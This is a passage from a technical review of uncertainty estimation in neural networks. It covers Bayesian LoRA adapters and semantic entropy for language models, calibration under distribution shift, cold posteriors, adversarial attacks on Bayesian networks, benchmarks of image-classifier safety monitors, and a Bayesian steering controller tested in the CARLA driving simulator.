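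Their headline result is a cut of up to 84% in calibration error, from 30.8% to 4.9%, compared with an ordinary adapter. They also tested temperature scaling, which had a calibration error of 12.8% on the same data, so the cut compared with temperature scaling is 62%. The table compares their method with temperature scaling on all six of their question sets, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

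| Question set | Calibration error, temperature scaling | Calibration error, Bayesian-LoRA | Negative log likelihood, temperature scaling | Negative log likelihood, Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 12.8% | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Winogrande, medium | 6.3% | 3.0% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.6% | 9.2% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.7% | 5.3% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 7.2% | 5.7% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
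| BoolQ | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Bayesian-LoRA does better in four of the six comparisons on each measure, but it does better on both measures for only two datasets. On the small Winogrande dataset, the source of the headline figure, its negative log likelihood is worse than the 0.69 that would result from giving each of the two answers a 50% probability, so it must still give some wrong answers with high confidence. Part of its advantage on other datasets comes from higher accuracy. On OpenBookQA, it answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.7% with temperature scaling.

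The evidence for Bayesian-LoRA is stronger on competition mathematics, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. With a 14-billion-parameter model, Lin and colleagues report a calibration error of 12.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, 10.7% with temperature scaling and 5.8% with Bayesian-LoRA. With a 30-billion-parameter model, temperature scaling only reduced the error from 8.96% to 8.94%, while Bayesian-LoRA reduced it to 6.3%. These figures have no error ranges, but they suggest that a single temperature may not be enough to calibrate a model when its output is longer than one letter.

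DALorRA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, treats a rank-8 adapter as a sum of eight simple components and switches each one on or off at random:

$$\Delta W = B\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\,A, \qquad z_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_j).$$

This resembles dropout, except that training sets the probabilities $p_j$ from the data. An 8-billion-parameter model needs only 520 of them, while BLoB adds 2.1 million parameters. DALorRA reduced calibration error from 9.8% to 3.1% on OpenBookQA and from 17.0% to 7.8% on the small Winogrande set. BLoB's errors were slightly higher, at 3.4% and 8.8%. The baselines don't include temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a single constant, so we can't tell from these results whether DALorRA does better than that simpler method.

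Training took 28% to 40% less time than with ordinary LoRA, but answering the test questions took 6.2 to 7.8 times as long. Zhang and colleagues add the two times and call the total comparable to LoRA's. That comparison is fair for an experiment but not for a deployed system, which engineers train once and may then run millions of times.

They also tried replacing the random switches with their average values $p_j$, which takes about as long as ordinary LoRA. They describe the resulting uncertainty estimates as still competitive. If so, much of the benefit may come from training with random switches, which discourages overfitting. A deployed system could then get that benefit without sampling.

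### From one letter to a whole answer

In most of these tests, the model only has to choose a letter. One forward pass gives a probability for every option, so ten posterior samples take ten passes. A written answer needs a pass for every token (a word or part of a word), so ten versions of a 200-token answer take about 2,000 passes.

The averaging also changes. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, each posterior sample has to score the whole answer before the computer averages:

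$$p(y_{1:T} \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, w_m).$$

Suppose one sample gives each token in a two-token answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives each a probability of 0.1. Averaging the probability of the whole answer gives $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$. Averaging token by token gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which is wrong because it ignores that the sample with the higher probability for the first token also has the higher probability for the second.

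Even the correct figure is little help in judging whether the answer is true. A 200-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of less than one in a billion, because there are so many other ways to write it. Good calibration on single tokens doesn't help much either. On a collection of Wikipedia text, Lin and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 1.5% for both ordinary LoRA and temperature scaling, and 1.4% for Bayesian-LoRA. A model this well calibrated on the next token can still state falsehoods.

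Zhang and colleagues tested short free-form answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They generated several answers to each question, each with a different posterior sample, and measured confidence as the share that matched. A correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about 82% of the time with both DALorRA and BLoB. Matching works for answers such as "Paris", but two paragraphs almost never match word for word. Every method in the comparison had a weight posterior, so the test doesn't show whether the posterior contributed anything beyond asking the same question several times.

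### Semantic entropy

Asking several times, without any posterior over the weights, is the idea behind semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. The model answers the same question several times, typically about ten, choosing its tokens at random according to their probabilities. A second model then checks pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If $p(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

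$$-\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log_2 p(c \mid x).$$

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about the capital of Australia, all equally probable. The entropy over wordings is 3.3 bits regardless of what the answers mean. If all ten mean Canberra, the semantic entropy is 0. If six mean Canberra and four mean Sydney, it is 0.97 bits, which is a good reason to look the answer up. For longer text, Farquhar and others later split an answer into separate claims, wrote questions about each claim, and had the model answer each question repeatedly.

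The method works with a model that engineers can't retrain, but it takes a lot of computation. Ten answers take ten times as much generation as one, and grouping them takes up to 90 further checks if every pair is checked in both directions. Using a weight posterior would add little computation, because each of the ten answers could come from a different adapter. The extra computation is therefore a weaker objection to Bayesian adapters here than in multiple choice, where a model without them needs only a single pass.

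Semantic entropy also measures only how much one model's answers vary in meaning. If all ten answers mean Sydney, the entropy is zero, even if Sydney is wrong. Zhang and colleagues object that methods based only on outputs bypass uncertainty about the parameters and don't fully capture the uncertainty left by fine-tuning on little data. The objection is fair, but adapters that share a frozen base model can also all repeat the same mistake.

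Probes are a substitute for repeated sampling that needs much less computation. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes the model's internal activations as input. In 2024, Jannik Kossen and others trained probes to predict semantic entropy. Engineers do the repeated sampling once, to produce training labels. After that, the probe needs only the activations from a single answer, or even from the question alone, and adds negligible time. The probes detected many of the same errors as full sampling but were less accurate.

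In 2025, Oscar Obeso and others trained probes on labels marking which names, dates and citations in long answers were invented. These probes flagged inventions while the model was writing, and were more reliable than semantic entropy. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy will tend to miss errors that the model repeats every time. Training on checked facts avoids this, but someone has to check the facts first, and the probe may not work as well on subjects that the checked examples left out.

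## Are the estimates right on unfamiliar, shifted or hostile inputs?

Engineers usually test an uncertainty estimate on data like the training data, but a car will eventually drive into fog, and someone may alter an image to fool the system. On such inputs the estimate can be wrong for three reasons. First, the approximate posterior may be a poor match for the true one. Second, the prior or the network's design may suit the problem so badly that even the true posterior is misleading. Third, the answer may depend on something that never varied in the training data, which therefore contain no information about its effect. More computation can reduce only the first error. Correcting the second requires better assumptions, and correcting the third requires examples in which the missing factor varies.

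### Calibration as the images get worse

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared seven methods on test data that differed increasingly from the training data. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. A 20-layer network classified the CIFAR-10 images, and a 50-layer network classified the ImageNet images. Ensembles had ten members, and the sampling methods averaged 128 predictions per image. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on undistorted images.

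Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the distortion grew, and good calibration on ordinary images did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. The table gives the calibration error over the 80 distorted versions of each test set. A quarter of those versions had an error at least as large as the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
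|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Mean-field inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

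Ovadia and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling works under mild shift, but that methods which account for epistemic uncertainty do significantly better as the shift grows. Their figures clearly support this for ensembles, but the evidence for the other methods is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the upper quartile was nearly the same for temperature scaling (0.180), dropout (0.174) and mean-field inference (0.187).

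The last-layer methods did not meaningfully improve on the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, and the better of the two only matched temperature scaling on ImageNet. This matters for a car because limiting the uncertainty to the last layer is one of the few ways to get an estimate quickly. The comparison did not include last-layer Laplace, but that method also treats the earlier layers as certain.

Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage does not come only from having more weights. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of 50.

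Temperature scaling can make calibration worse when inputs drift. Ovadia and colleagues simulated drift in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements by replacing some category values with random ones. The ordinary network had a median calibration error of 0.097, which rose to 0.113 with temperature scaling. Ensembles did no better than the ordinary network, at 0.100, while dropout reached 0.085.

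In a harder test, on bacterial DNA, the networks learned ten classes of bacteria and then saw a mixture of those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. Even with the best method, a system that acted on every answer given with at least 90% confidence would have been wrong on more than 35% of them.

Mean-field inference performed best under strong shift on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, but the researchers struggled to get it to work at all on ImageNet. Results on digits are therefore a weak guide to larger systems, yet much of the research on faithful posteriors and on attacks uses digits.

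The 2019 ranking comes from networks that are small by current standards. The general warning has held up better, and the 2026 review by Gillis and Trappenberg supports it, although temperature scaling did about as well as Bayesian adapters on the noisy radiology images. Ensembles have the best record under shift, but that record doesn't justify trusting a stated probability on a kind of input that nobody has tested.

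### Cold posteriors

If the prior and the model were right, the true posterior should give the best predictions on average. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it did not. They compared it with sharpened versions of itself. With $U(w)$ again standing for the negative logarithm of the likelihood times the prior, a posterior at temperature $T$ is

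$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto e^{-U(w)/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the true posterior, and as $T$ approaches 0 all the probability concentrates at its highest peaks. A "cold" posterior has $T$ below 1. Setting $T = 0.01$ has the same effect as counting every training example 100 times and raising the prior to the 100th power. Temperature scaling is a different operation that does not change the weights.

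Wenzel and colleagues used small batches of data to sample the weights of a 20-layer CIFAR-10 image classifier, and kept 27 sets. At temperature $T = 1$, the averaged predictions were worse than those of one conventionally trained network. Temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy, log likelihood and calibration, and the average beat the conventional network even at $T = 0.0001$. A second network, a classifier of film reviews as positive or negative, did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

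Many researchers had already been cooling their posteriors, in one earlier paper because of a programming mistake. In variational inference, several groups had reduced the weight on the ELBO's penalty term, in one case to as little as 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a deep Bayesian network performed well at $T = 1$.

They first checked whether the sampler was at fault. On artificial problems with labels generated from the prior, their sampler gave results close to those of HMC, and both did best at $T = 1$. These test networks had only ten hidden units per layer, so the agreement is weak evidence about a 20-layer network. But the sampler also passed checks on the full-sized networks, and changing the batch size did not remove the effect.

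The prior seemed a more likely cause of the problem. Networks drawn at random from it tended to put nearly every CIFAR-10 image into the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing any data. But changing the prior's width did not fix the problem, and larger networks needed lower temperatures.

A year later, Izmailov and colleagues ran a large HMC experiment and found little evidence of the effect, with near-optimal performance at $T = 1$. They attributed the earlier result largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. Augmentation breaks the link between the training objective and a proper likelihood, because the copies are neither new examples nor exact repeats. The HMC runs used no augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had used it on CIFAR-10 but not for the film reviews, so it can't explain both of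 their results.

Later work found several causes of the cold posterior effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with augmentation alone, with the prior alone, and with data curation alone (keeping only examples whose labels are clear). *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) describes the conditions for the effect as hard to pinpoint. It notes, for example, that priors based on the data seem to weaken the effect in small models and strengthen it in large ones. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, meaning that the standard posterior fits the training data too loosely, and that cooling is a legitimate way to correct this.

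Whichever explanation is right, better sampling alone won't fix a posterior that rests on a poor prior or likelihood. Engineers can choose $T$ on held-out data, as they do for temperature scaling. But this tunes the spread of the predictions to familiar inputs, so it isn't guaranteed to suit unfamiliar conditions such as fog.

### When a more faithful posterior does worse

HMC can be less accurate than a single conventionally trained network under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, HMC was more accurate by more than five percentage points. But *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that on the most heavily pixelated images, the HMC average was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%.

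The cause lies in input features that never vary in training. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are always black, which the computer stores as zero. A weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight $w_k$ as independent of the others, Bayes' rule leaves it exactly where it started:

$$p(w_k \mid D) = p(w_k).$$

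Every posterior sample therefore has a random value for this weight. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights instead pushes it to zero, because a nonzero value adds to the penalty without improving the fit.

Suppose 100 border pixels are always black in training, the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, and fog raises all of these pixels to half brightness. The fog then adds a random amount to each hidden unit's input, with a standard deviation across posterior samples of $0.1 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$. The conventional network's weights for these pixels are zero, so fog at the border does not affect it.

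Averaging many samples doesn't remove the disturbance. In a linear model, its positive and negative values would cancel, but a ReLU unit passes on the positive values and blocks the negative ones. If the unit's input would otherwise be 0, its average output is about 0.2 instead of 0, and the later layers receive a signal unrelated to the digit.

This can also happen with pixels that aren't black. If two pixels are equal in every training image, the data determine only the sum of their weights. Noise that makes one pixel brighter by $e$ and the other darker by $e$ changes the unit's input by $(w_1 - w_2)e$, and the data don't constrain $w_1 - w_2$. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues show that any linear dependency among the inputs can cause this problem. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly equal, which fits their finding that noise was especially damaging on CIFAR-10.

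They repeated the tests with smaller networks, using one HMC chain of 100 rounds and discarding the first ten. On MNIST digits with added fog or altered brightness, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten kept its accuracy above 90%. The Bayesian networks were most competitive when the digits were only rotated, shifted or stretched. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the convolutional Bayesian ones scored almost 20 percentage points below a single conventional network. But on a different collection of photographs, they did better than the single network, and only the ensemble scored higher. Cooling the posterior to $T = 0.01$ helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average.

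A Bayesian network that loses accuracy on shifted inputs can still be useful as a safety monitor. Its training data contained no information about the border pixels, so its uncertainty is appropriate when they light up. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC was good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though its predictions under domain shift were surprisingly poor. The conventional network is more accurate in fog because it ignores features that never varied in training. But if the new feature were a warning light at the edge of the image that was always off during training, ignoring it would be dangerous, and the conventional network's confidence would give no sign of the problem.

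Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that gives low variance to first-layer weights in directions where the training inputs don't vary. This prior improves accuracy under shift because it assumes that unfamiliar features can safely be ignored. That assumption is reasonable for fog at the border of a digit image, but the training data cannot confirm it for a car.

Many approximate methods avoid the problem. In an ensemble, for instance, conventional training drives the weights that the data leave undetermined towards zero in every member. The Laplace approximation instead reverts to the prior for such weights, so sampling from it should cause the same problem as HMC. If engineers use the single-pass formula for two classes, the trained network still determines the predicted class and the extra variance only lowers its confidence, which in theory is close to what a monitor needs.

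These results also weaken the common practice of judging approximations by how closely they match HMC. The case for calling ensembles Bayesian rests partly on how closely their predictions match HMC's on CIFAR-10, but on pixelated images matching HMC would be a fault. Engineers can use HMC to learn what their prior and data imply, but not whether the prior suits the conditions the system will meet on the road.

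### Inputs altered on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too little to matter to a person, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Because Bayesian neural networks are meant to report high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, many researchers expected them to resist or at least detect such changes.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason for this hope. Natural images fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. With unlimited data, a very wide network becomes perfectly accurate on that surface, so only a step off the surface can fool it. Each network drawn from the posterior may be very sensitive to such steps, but different networks are sensitive in opposite directions.

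The two equal pixels show how the sensitivities cancel. Suppose the correct output is the pixels' shared value and the model is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both fit perfectly, and a symmetric prior gives them the same plausibility. If someone raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, the output rises by 0.08 with the first pair of weights and falls by 0.08 with the other. The average does not move. For an infinitely wide network $f$, Bortolussi and colleagues prove that

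$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x^{\perp} f(x, w)\big] = 0,$$

where $\nabla_x^{\perp}$ is the slope in directions that leave the surface. Many attacks use the slope to decide how to change the image, so a zero slope would stop them.

The proof requires an infinitely wide network, the true posterior, independent Gaussian priors and data that lie on a flat surface. In a small experiment with data on a flat surface, the average slope off the surface was 0.013 for an HMC network with 512 hidden units and 0.123 for a conventional one. On MNIST, Bortolussi and colleagues report that attacks failed on 86% of images with HMC, 51% with mean-field inference and 33% with conventional training. The HMC network was less accurate before any attack, at 91% compared with 98% for conventional training.

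Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind several claims of this kind and found programming errors that weakened the attacks and made the networks look robust. The code for the MNIST experiments applied the softmax function twice. Very large raw scores also caused numerical overflow, which set the computed gradient to zero for many images. Feng and colleagues quote reported accuracies under attack of 97.0% for HMC and 93.8% for mean-field inference. After they corrected the code, these fell to 2.2% and 0.07%.

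They found similar errors in 2018 work by Smith and Gal, which had reported that epistemic uncertainty from dropout helps detect adversarial images of cats and dogs. Its code also applied softmax twice, let information leak between test images, and cropped the noisy comparison images wrongly. With the errors fixed, detection was no better than chance. In a third case, Zhang and others had tested a 2021 defence on one randomly drawn network instead of on the averaged prediction. Correcting this and using standard settings cut the defence's accuracy under a weak attack from 44% to 24%.

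Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests with four inference methods: HMC, dropout, mean-field inference, and function-space variational inference, which fits the approximation through the network's outputs. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole model and can draw samples from its posterior. The first task was to classify altered images correctly, and the second was to reject them based on high uncertainty.

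The detection score in the table is the average accuracy on the images the system keeps as it rejects more of them, starting with the most uncertain. Half the images are altered. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that rejects all the unaltered images first 12.5%. FashionMNIST is a dataset of small clothing images.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary MNIST | Accuracy, attacked MNIST | Detection score, MNIST | Detection score, FashionMNIST |
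|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60.2% | 41.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27.3% | 28.9% |
| Mean-field inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| Function-space inference | 99.3% | 0.6% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Conventional network | 99.3% | 1.1% | – | – |

The Bayesian networks were no more accurate under attack than the conventional one. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and no HMC, accuracy fell from about 94% to between 4% and 5% for both Bayesian and conventional networks. The Bayesian networks also had no advantage when the attacks made smaller changes to the images. That matters because Bortolussi and colleagues had allowed only a third as much change per pixel on MNIST as Feng and colleagues did in their main test.

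Detection failed almost as completely. With the three methods that need less computation, the model was more certain about altered images than ordinary ones, so rejecting uncertain images made the system less accurate. HMC detected attacks on MNIST better than chance, but not on FashionMNIST. A network with a more faithful posterior may be slightly harder to fool, but nobody can run HMC on the networks a car uses.

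The third task was to detect images from an unfamiliar collection, a standard use of Bayesian neural networks. Methods trained on MNIST's handwritten digits scored about 84% when half the test images showed clothing. Small, deliberate changes to the clothing images cut the score to 47% for HMC and to between 15% and 20% for the other methods, while random noise of similar size had almost no effect. Under such an attack, a monitor that hands unfamiliar images to a human could hand over the familiar ones and keep the unfamiliar ones.

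Feng and colleagues accept the theorem and dispute only the experiments. The theorem offers little protection in practice for several reasons. The slopes cancel only when averaged over the whole posterior, and the average of 50 random slopes with a true mean of zero is still typically about 14% as large as a single slope. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that an attack may need only the slope's direction, so making the slope small isn't enough. An approximate posterior may not contain networks with opposing slopes in equal proportion. The theorem also applies to the slope at the original image, while an attacker can move some distance away from it.

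The last limitation connects the theorem to the problem with fog, because the important weights in both cases are those that the training data leave undetermined. Near the training data, the effects of these weights cancel in the average, which makes the network look robust. Further away, the ReLU units prevent this cancellation, and the same weights make the predictions unstable.

These tests assume the worst case, an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and don't measure how well the methods handle dirt on a lens. Their results still mean that low uncertainty can't be taken as evidence that nobody has tampered with an image.

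### Telling noise from ignorance

An uncertainty estimate would be more useful to a monitor if it showed how much of the uncertainty was epistemic, or due to a lack of knowledge. The monitor might then take another look at a blurred sign but involve a human when an object is unfamiliar. The tests on altered images provide no evidence that this distinction helps. After correcting the code for the images of cats and dogs, Feng and colleagues found no advantage in using epistemic uncertainty over total uncertainty, and they used only the total in their own experiments.

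High total uncertainty doesn't show that a model's epistemic uncertainty is high either. When Ovadia and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods. Temperature scaling uses a single network, so its epistemic uncertainty is always zero by the standard formula.

Changing the posterior temperature can also change the split, even when the data stay the same. Suppose a regression model has an exactly Gaussian posterior. For some input, the predicted means have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so 80% of the total variance counts as epistemic. Cooling the posterior to $T = 0.01$ multiplies the epistemic variance by 0.01, which reduces it to 0.04, or about 4% of the new total. An engineer who cooled the posterior to improve accuracy would also change how the uncertainty is labelled,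 from mostly epistemic to mostly noise.

The two terms tend to rise and fall together in large networks, which is another reason to doubt the split. Most of the evidence for the split comes from ranking inputs, as in the active-learning test of Bayesian adapters, but that test did not isolate the effect of the ranking.

As with evidential networks, ranking inputs by uncertainty depends only on the order of the estimates, while a fixed threshold also depends on their scale. In the regression example, cooling multiplies the epistemic variance of every input by the same factor, so the most uncertain input still ranks first. A fixed threshold of 1 would have flagged that input before cooling but not afterwards. Anyone who uses such a threshold at runtime has to set it again after each change to the prior, the temperature or the dropout rate, and needs examples of unfamiliar inputs to do so.

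## What has happened when running systems acted on them?

The value of an uncertainty threshold depends on how many collisions or other errors it prevents, how often it stops the system needlessly, and how many cases it hands to people. Needless stops must be counted because a car that never moves would also avoid collisions. Much of the evidence on these outcomes comes from driving, in simulators and on recorded images.

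### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Researchers often test an uncertainty estimate by mixing familiar images with unfamiliar ones and checking whether the scores separate them. A running system needs to know something else, which is whether the prediction it is about to use is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right. If $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, the scope is

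$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

A perfect monitor accepts every input in the scope and rejects all others. Even a detector that recognises every unusual input can fall short of this, by rejecting unusual inputs that the model would have handled correctly or accepting ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong.

Their example of brightened photographs shows how large the difference can be. A 34-layer network classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 80.4% of the same images at a brightness factor of 2. In a test with 100 images of each kind, the network would make about 6 errors on the ordinary images and 20 on the brightened ones. A detector that flags exactly the brightened images would catch 76% of the errors, but 80% of its alarms would be for images the network classified correctly. If only one image in 100 were brightened, the same detector would catch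 about 3% of the errors, because nearly all of them would occur on ordinary images.

Guérin and colleagues measured the effect in 54 tests, combining three image collections, nine sets of unusual images for each, and two networks. They knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a perfect detector. When the unusual images showed classes the network had never learned, every rejection was justified, since the network could not have been right. Even so, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of those tests. When the unusual images were instead blurred, brightened, pixelated or altered by an attacker, it missed more errors and also discarded many correct answers.

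In a comparison of six real monitors, none of them Bayesian, the ranking depended on the task. A monitor called Outside-the-Box records the range of a network's internal values during training and rejects inputs that fall outside it. It caught the largest share of errors but had no similar lead in detecting unusual images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its published scores on unusual images could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

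A Bayesian monitor that acts only on epistemic uncertainty can miss errors on familiar inputs, because many of those errors come from ambiguity, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a van. Total uncertainty also rises with ambiguity, but a monitor that uses it still misses errors that the network makes with confidence. Ferreira and colleagues report in their survey that monitors based on a classifier's output scores have shown promise at detecting unusual inputs but seem to do worse at detecting errors.

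### Monitors that made the system worse

A monitor can also discard good answers, so the important comparison is between the whole system with and without it. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison for three published monitors: Outside-the-Box; ALOOC, which tries to reconstruct each image and rejects those it reconstructs badly; and ODIN, which applies temperature scaling to the classifier's output and rejects images with low confidence. Whenever a monitor raised an alarm, the system discarded the classifier's answer.

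The researchers built 79 test sets from traffic signs and everyday objects, adding unfamiliar classes, noise, sensor failures, weather changes and deliberate attacks. They scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than guessing. The scores also varied widely between conditions. On traffic signs, the monitor ALOOC scored 0.81 in heavy snow and −0.28 in heavy fog.

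The results on ordinary images may matter most, because a deployed system processes more of them than any other kind. The table gives the whole system's score on these images.

| System | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| With ALOOC | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With Outside-the-Box | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| With ODIN | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Every monitor made the system worse. When a classifier is nearly always right, a monitor has few errors to catch and many correct answers it could wrongly discard, so even a modest rate of false alarms does more harm than good. The monitors were also slow. On a laptop processor, the fastest took 25 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for the classification itself.

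This is only indirect evidence about Bayesian methods, since none of the three monitors approximates a posterior, but a Bayesian monitor on an accurate classifier would also have few errors to catch. The classifier was small, with about 100,000 weights, and the researchers had to choose some of the thresholds because the original papers didn't give them. But all three monitors had outperformed competing methods in those papers, so their good published results did not carry over to new conditions.

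### A Bayesian car in a simulator

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore and colleagues (2019) let a Bayesian neural network steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and used the network's uncertainty to trigger the brakes. The network was a version of PilotNet, which Nvidia designed to turn camera images directly into steering commands. It chose a steering angle from one forward-facing image, reduced to 64 by 48 greyscale pixels. Only the last three or four layers were Bayesian, with a posterior from Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). All the training images showed clear weather at noon.

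The main warning signal was the share of posterior samples that roughly agreed with the chosen angle. If $\pi(o)$ is the angle chosen for image $o$, and $f^w(o)$ is the angle that a network with sampled weights $w$ would choose, the confidence is

$$\eta_2 = P_w\big(|f^w(o) - \pi(o)| \le \varepsilon\big).$$

Falconmore's Oxford thesis, *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety* (2022), develops the same experiments and uses the example of an obstacle in the middle of the road to explain why such a measure is needed. If half the samples steer left and half steer right, the average angle points the car straight at the obstacle. With a small $\varepsilon$, almost no sample agrees with that average, so the confidence is close to zero and the car has a reason to stop.

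Before the monitored drive, the researchers placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car, let the car drive without emergency braking, and recorded how its uncertainty changed as it approached. They used these runs to set the thresholds. The runs were closed-loop, meaning that each steering decision affected what the camera captured next. Images recorded from another driver would have been a poorer guide because they don't include this effect.

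During the drive, the computer drew posterior samples for each new image and compared the results with the thresholds. If the confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. Below 0.6, it braked and asked the operator to take over. If the confidence was high enough but the mutual information exceeded 0.45, the car only slowed down.

The signal prevented most collisions in an unfamiliar location, raising the mean-field controller's estimated probability of a safe run from 0.00 to 0.90, with a margin of error of 0.05. In the location where the car had trained, the probability was 1.00 and the car never asked the operator to take over.

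However, the researchers had set the thresholds by watching the car approach the same kind of obstacle, so the result applies to a hazard they had anticipated. They also checked for needless stops only in the training location, so the car might also have stopped on an unfamiliar road with nothing on it. A real car would encounter many more such roads than stationary vehicles in its lane. Falconmore's maps of the roundabout test give some reason to suspect that needless stops would occur, because the HMC controller's uncertainty rose before the car had to choose its path, and choosing a path is a routine part of driving.

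All three controllers in the comparison were Bayesian, so the results don't show whether the softmax probabilities of a single conventional network would have given an equally good warning.

### Twenty metres of warning

Falconmore reports that the HMC controller began warning about 20 metres before a collision. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, which leaves 6 metres, or less than half a second, for the computer to react. At 100 km/h the car needs 55 metres, so the warning would come too late.

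Handing control to a person leaves even less margin. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react travels 14 of the 20 metres before braking. Automatic braking could use this warning in town, but asking the operator to take over would probably not prevent the collision.

Falconmore puts the extra time needed to compute the uncertainty at microseconds. That may be realistic for a controller with such small images and only a few random layers, because the fixed layers need to run only once per image. Repeated passes through a whole ResNet-18 on a small processor would take longer.

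### What the offline test found

The same two works also report offline tests of the controllers, in which a simulated car entered a roundabout and took the first exit. The tests used enough simulations to estimate, within a chosen margin of error, the probability that the car would stay inside fixed safety boundaries. They did not involve the braking system, so these probabilities describe how well each controller steered.

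| Inference method | Clear noon | Afternoon | Rain | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| HMC | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The dropout controller performed perfectly in the weather it had trained in but failed completely in the rain. A test in clear weather alone would have ranked it first. Michelmore and colleagues suggest using such results to decide which training data to collect next. They expect that retraining the controller in all weathers would probably give it a perfect score. According to Falconmore, a test on this scale takes about an hour and a half on one desktop graphics card.

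HMC steered worse than mean-field inference, even though it should have the most faithful posterior. It tended to run into the kerb and side wall, while the mean-field controller mostly strayed into the centre lane. This fits the finding that HMC can lose accuracy when conditions change, but it is weak evidence that changed conditions were the cause, because this HMC took only ten leapfrog steps per sample and may have explored the posterior poorly.

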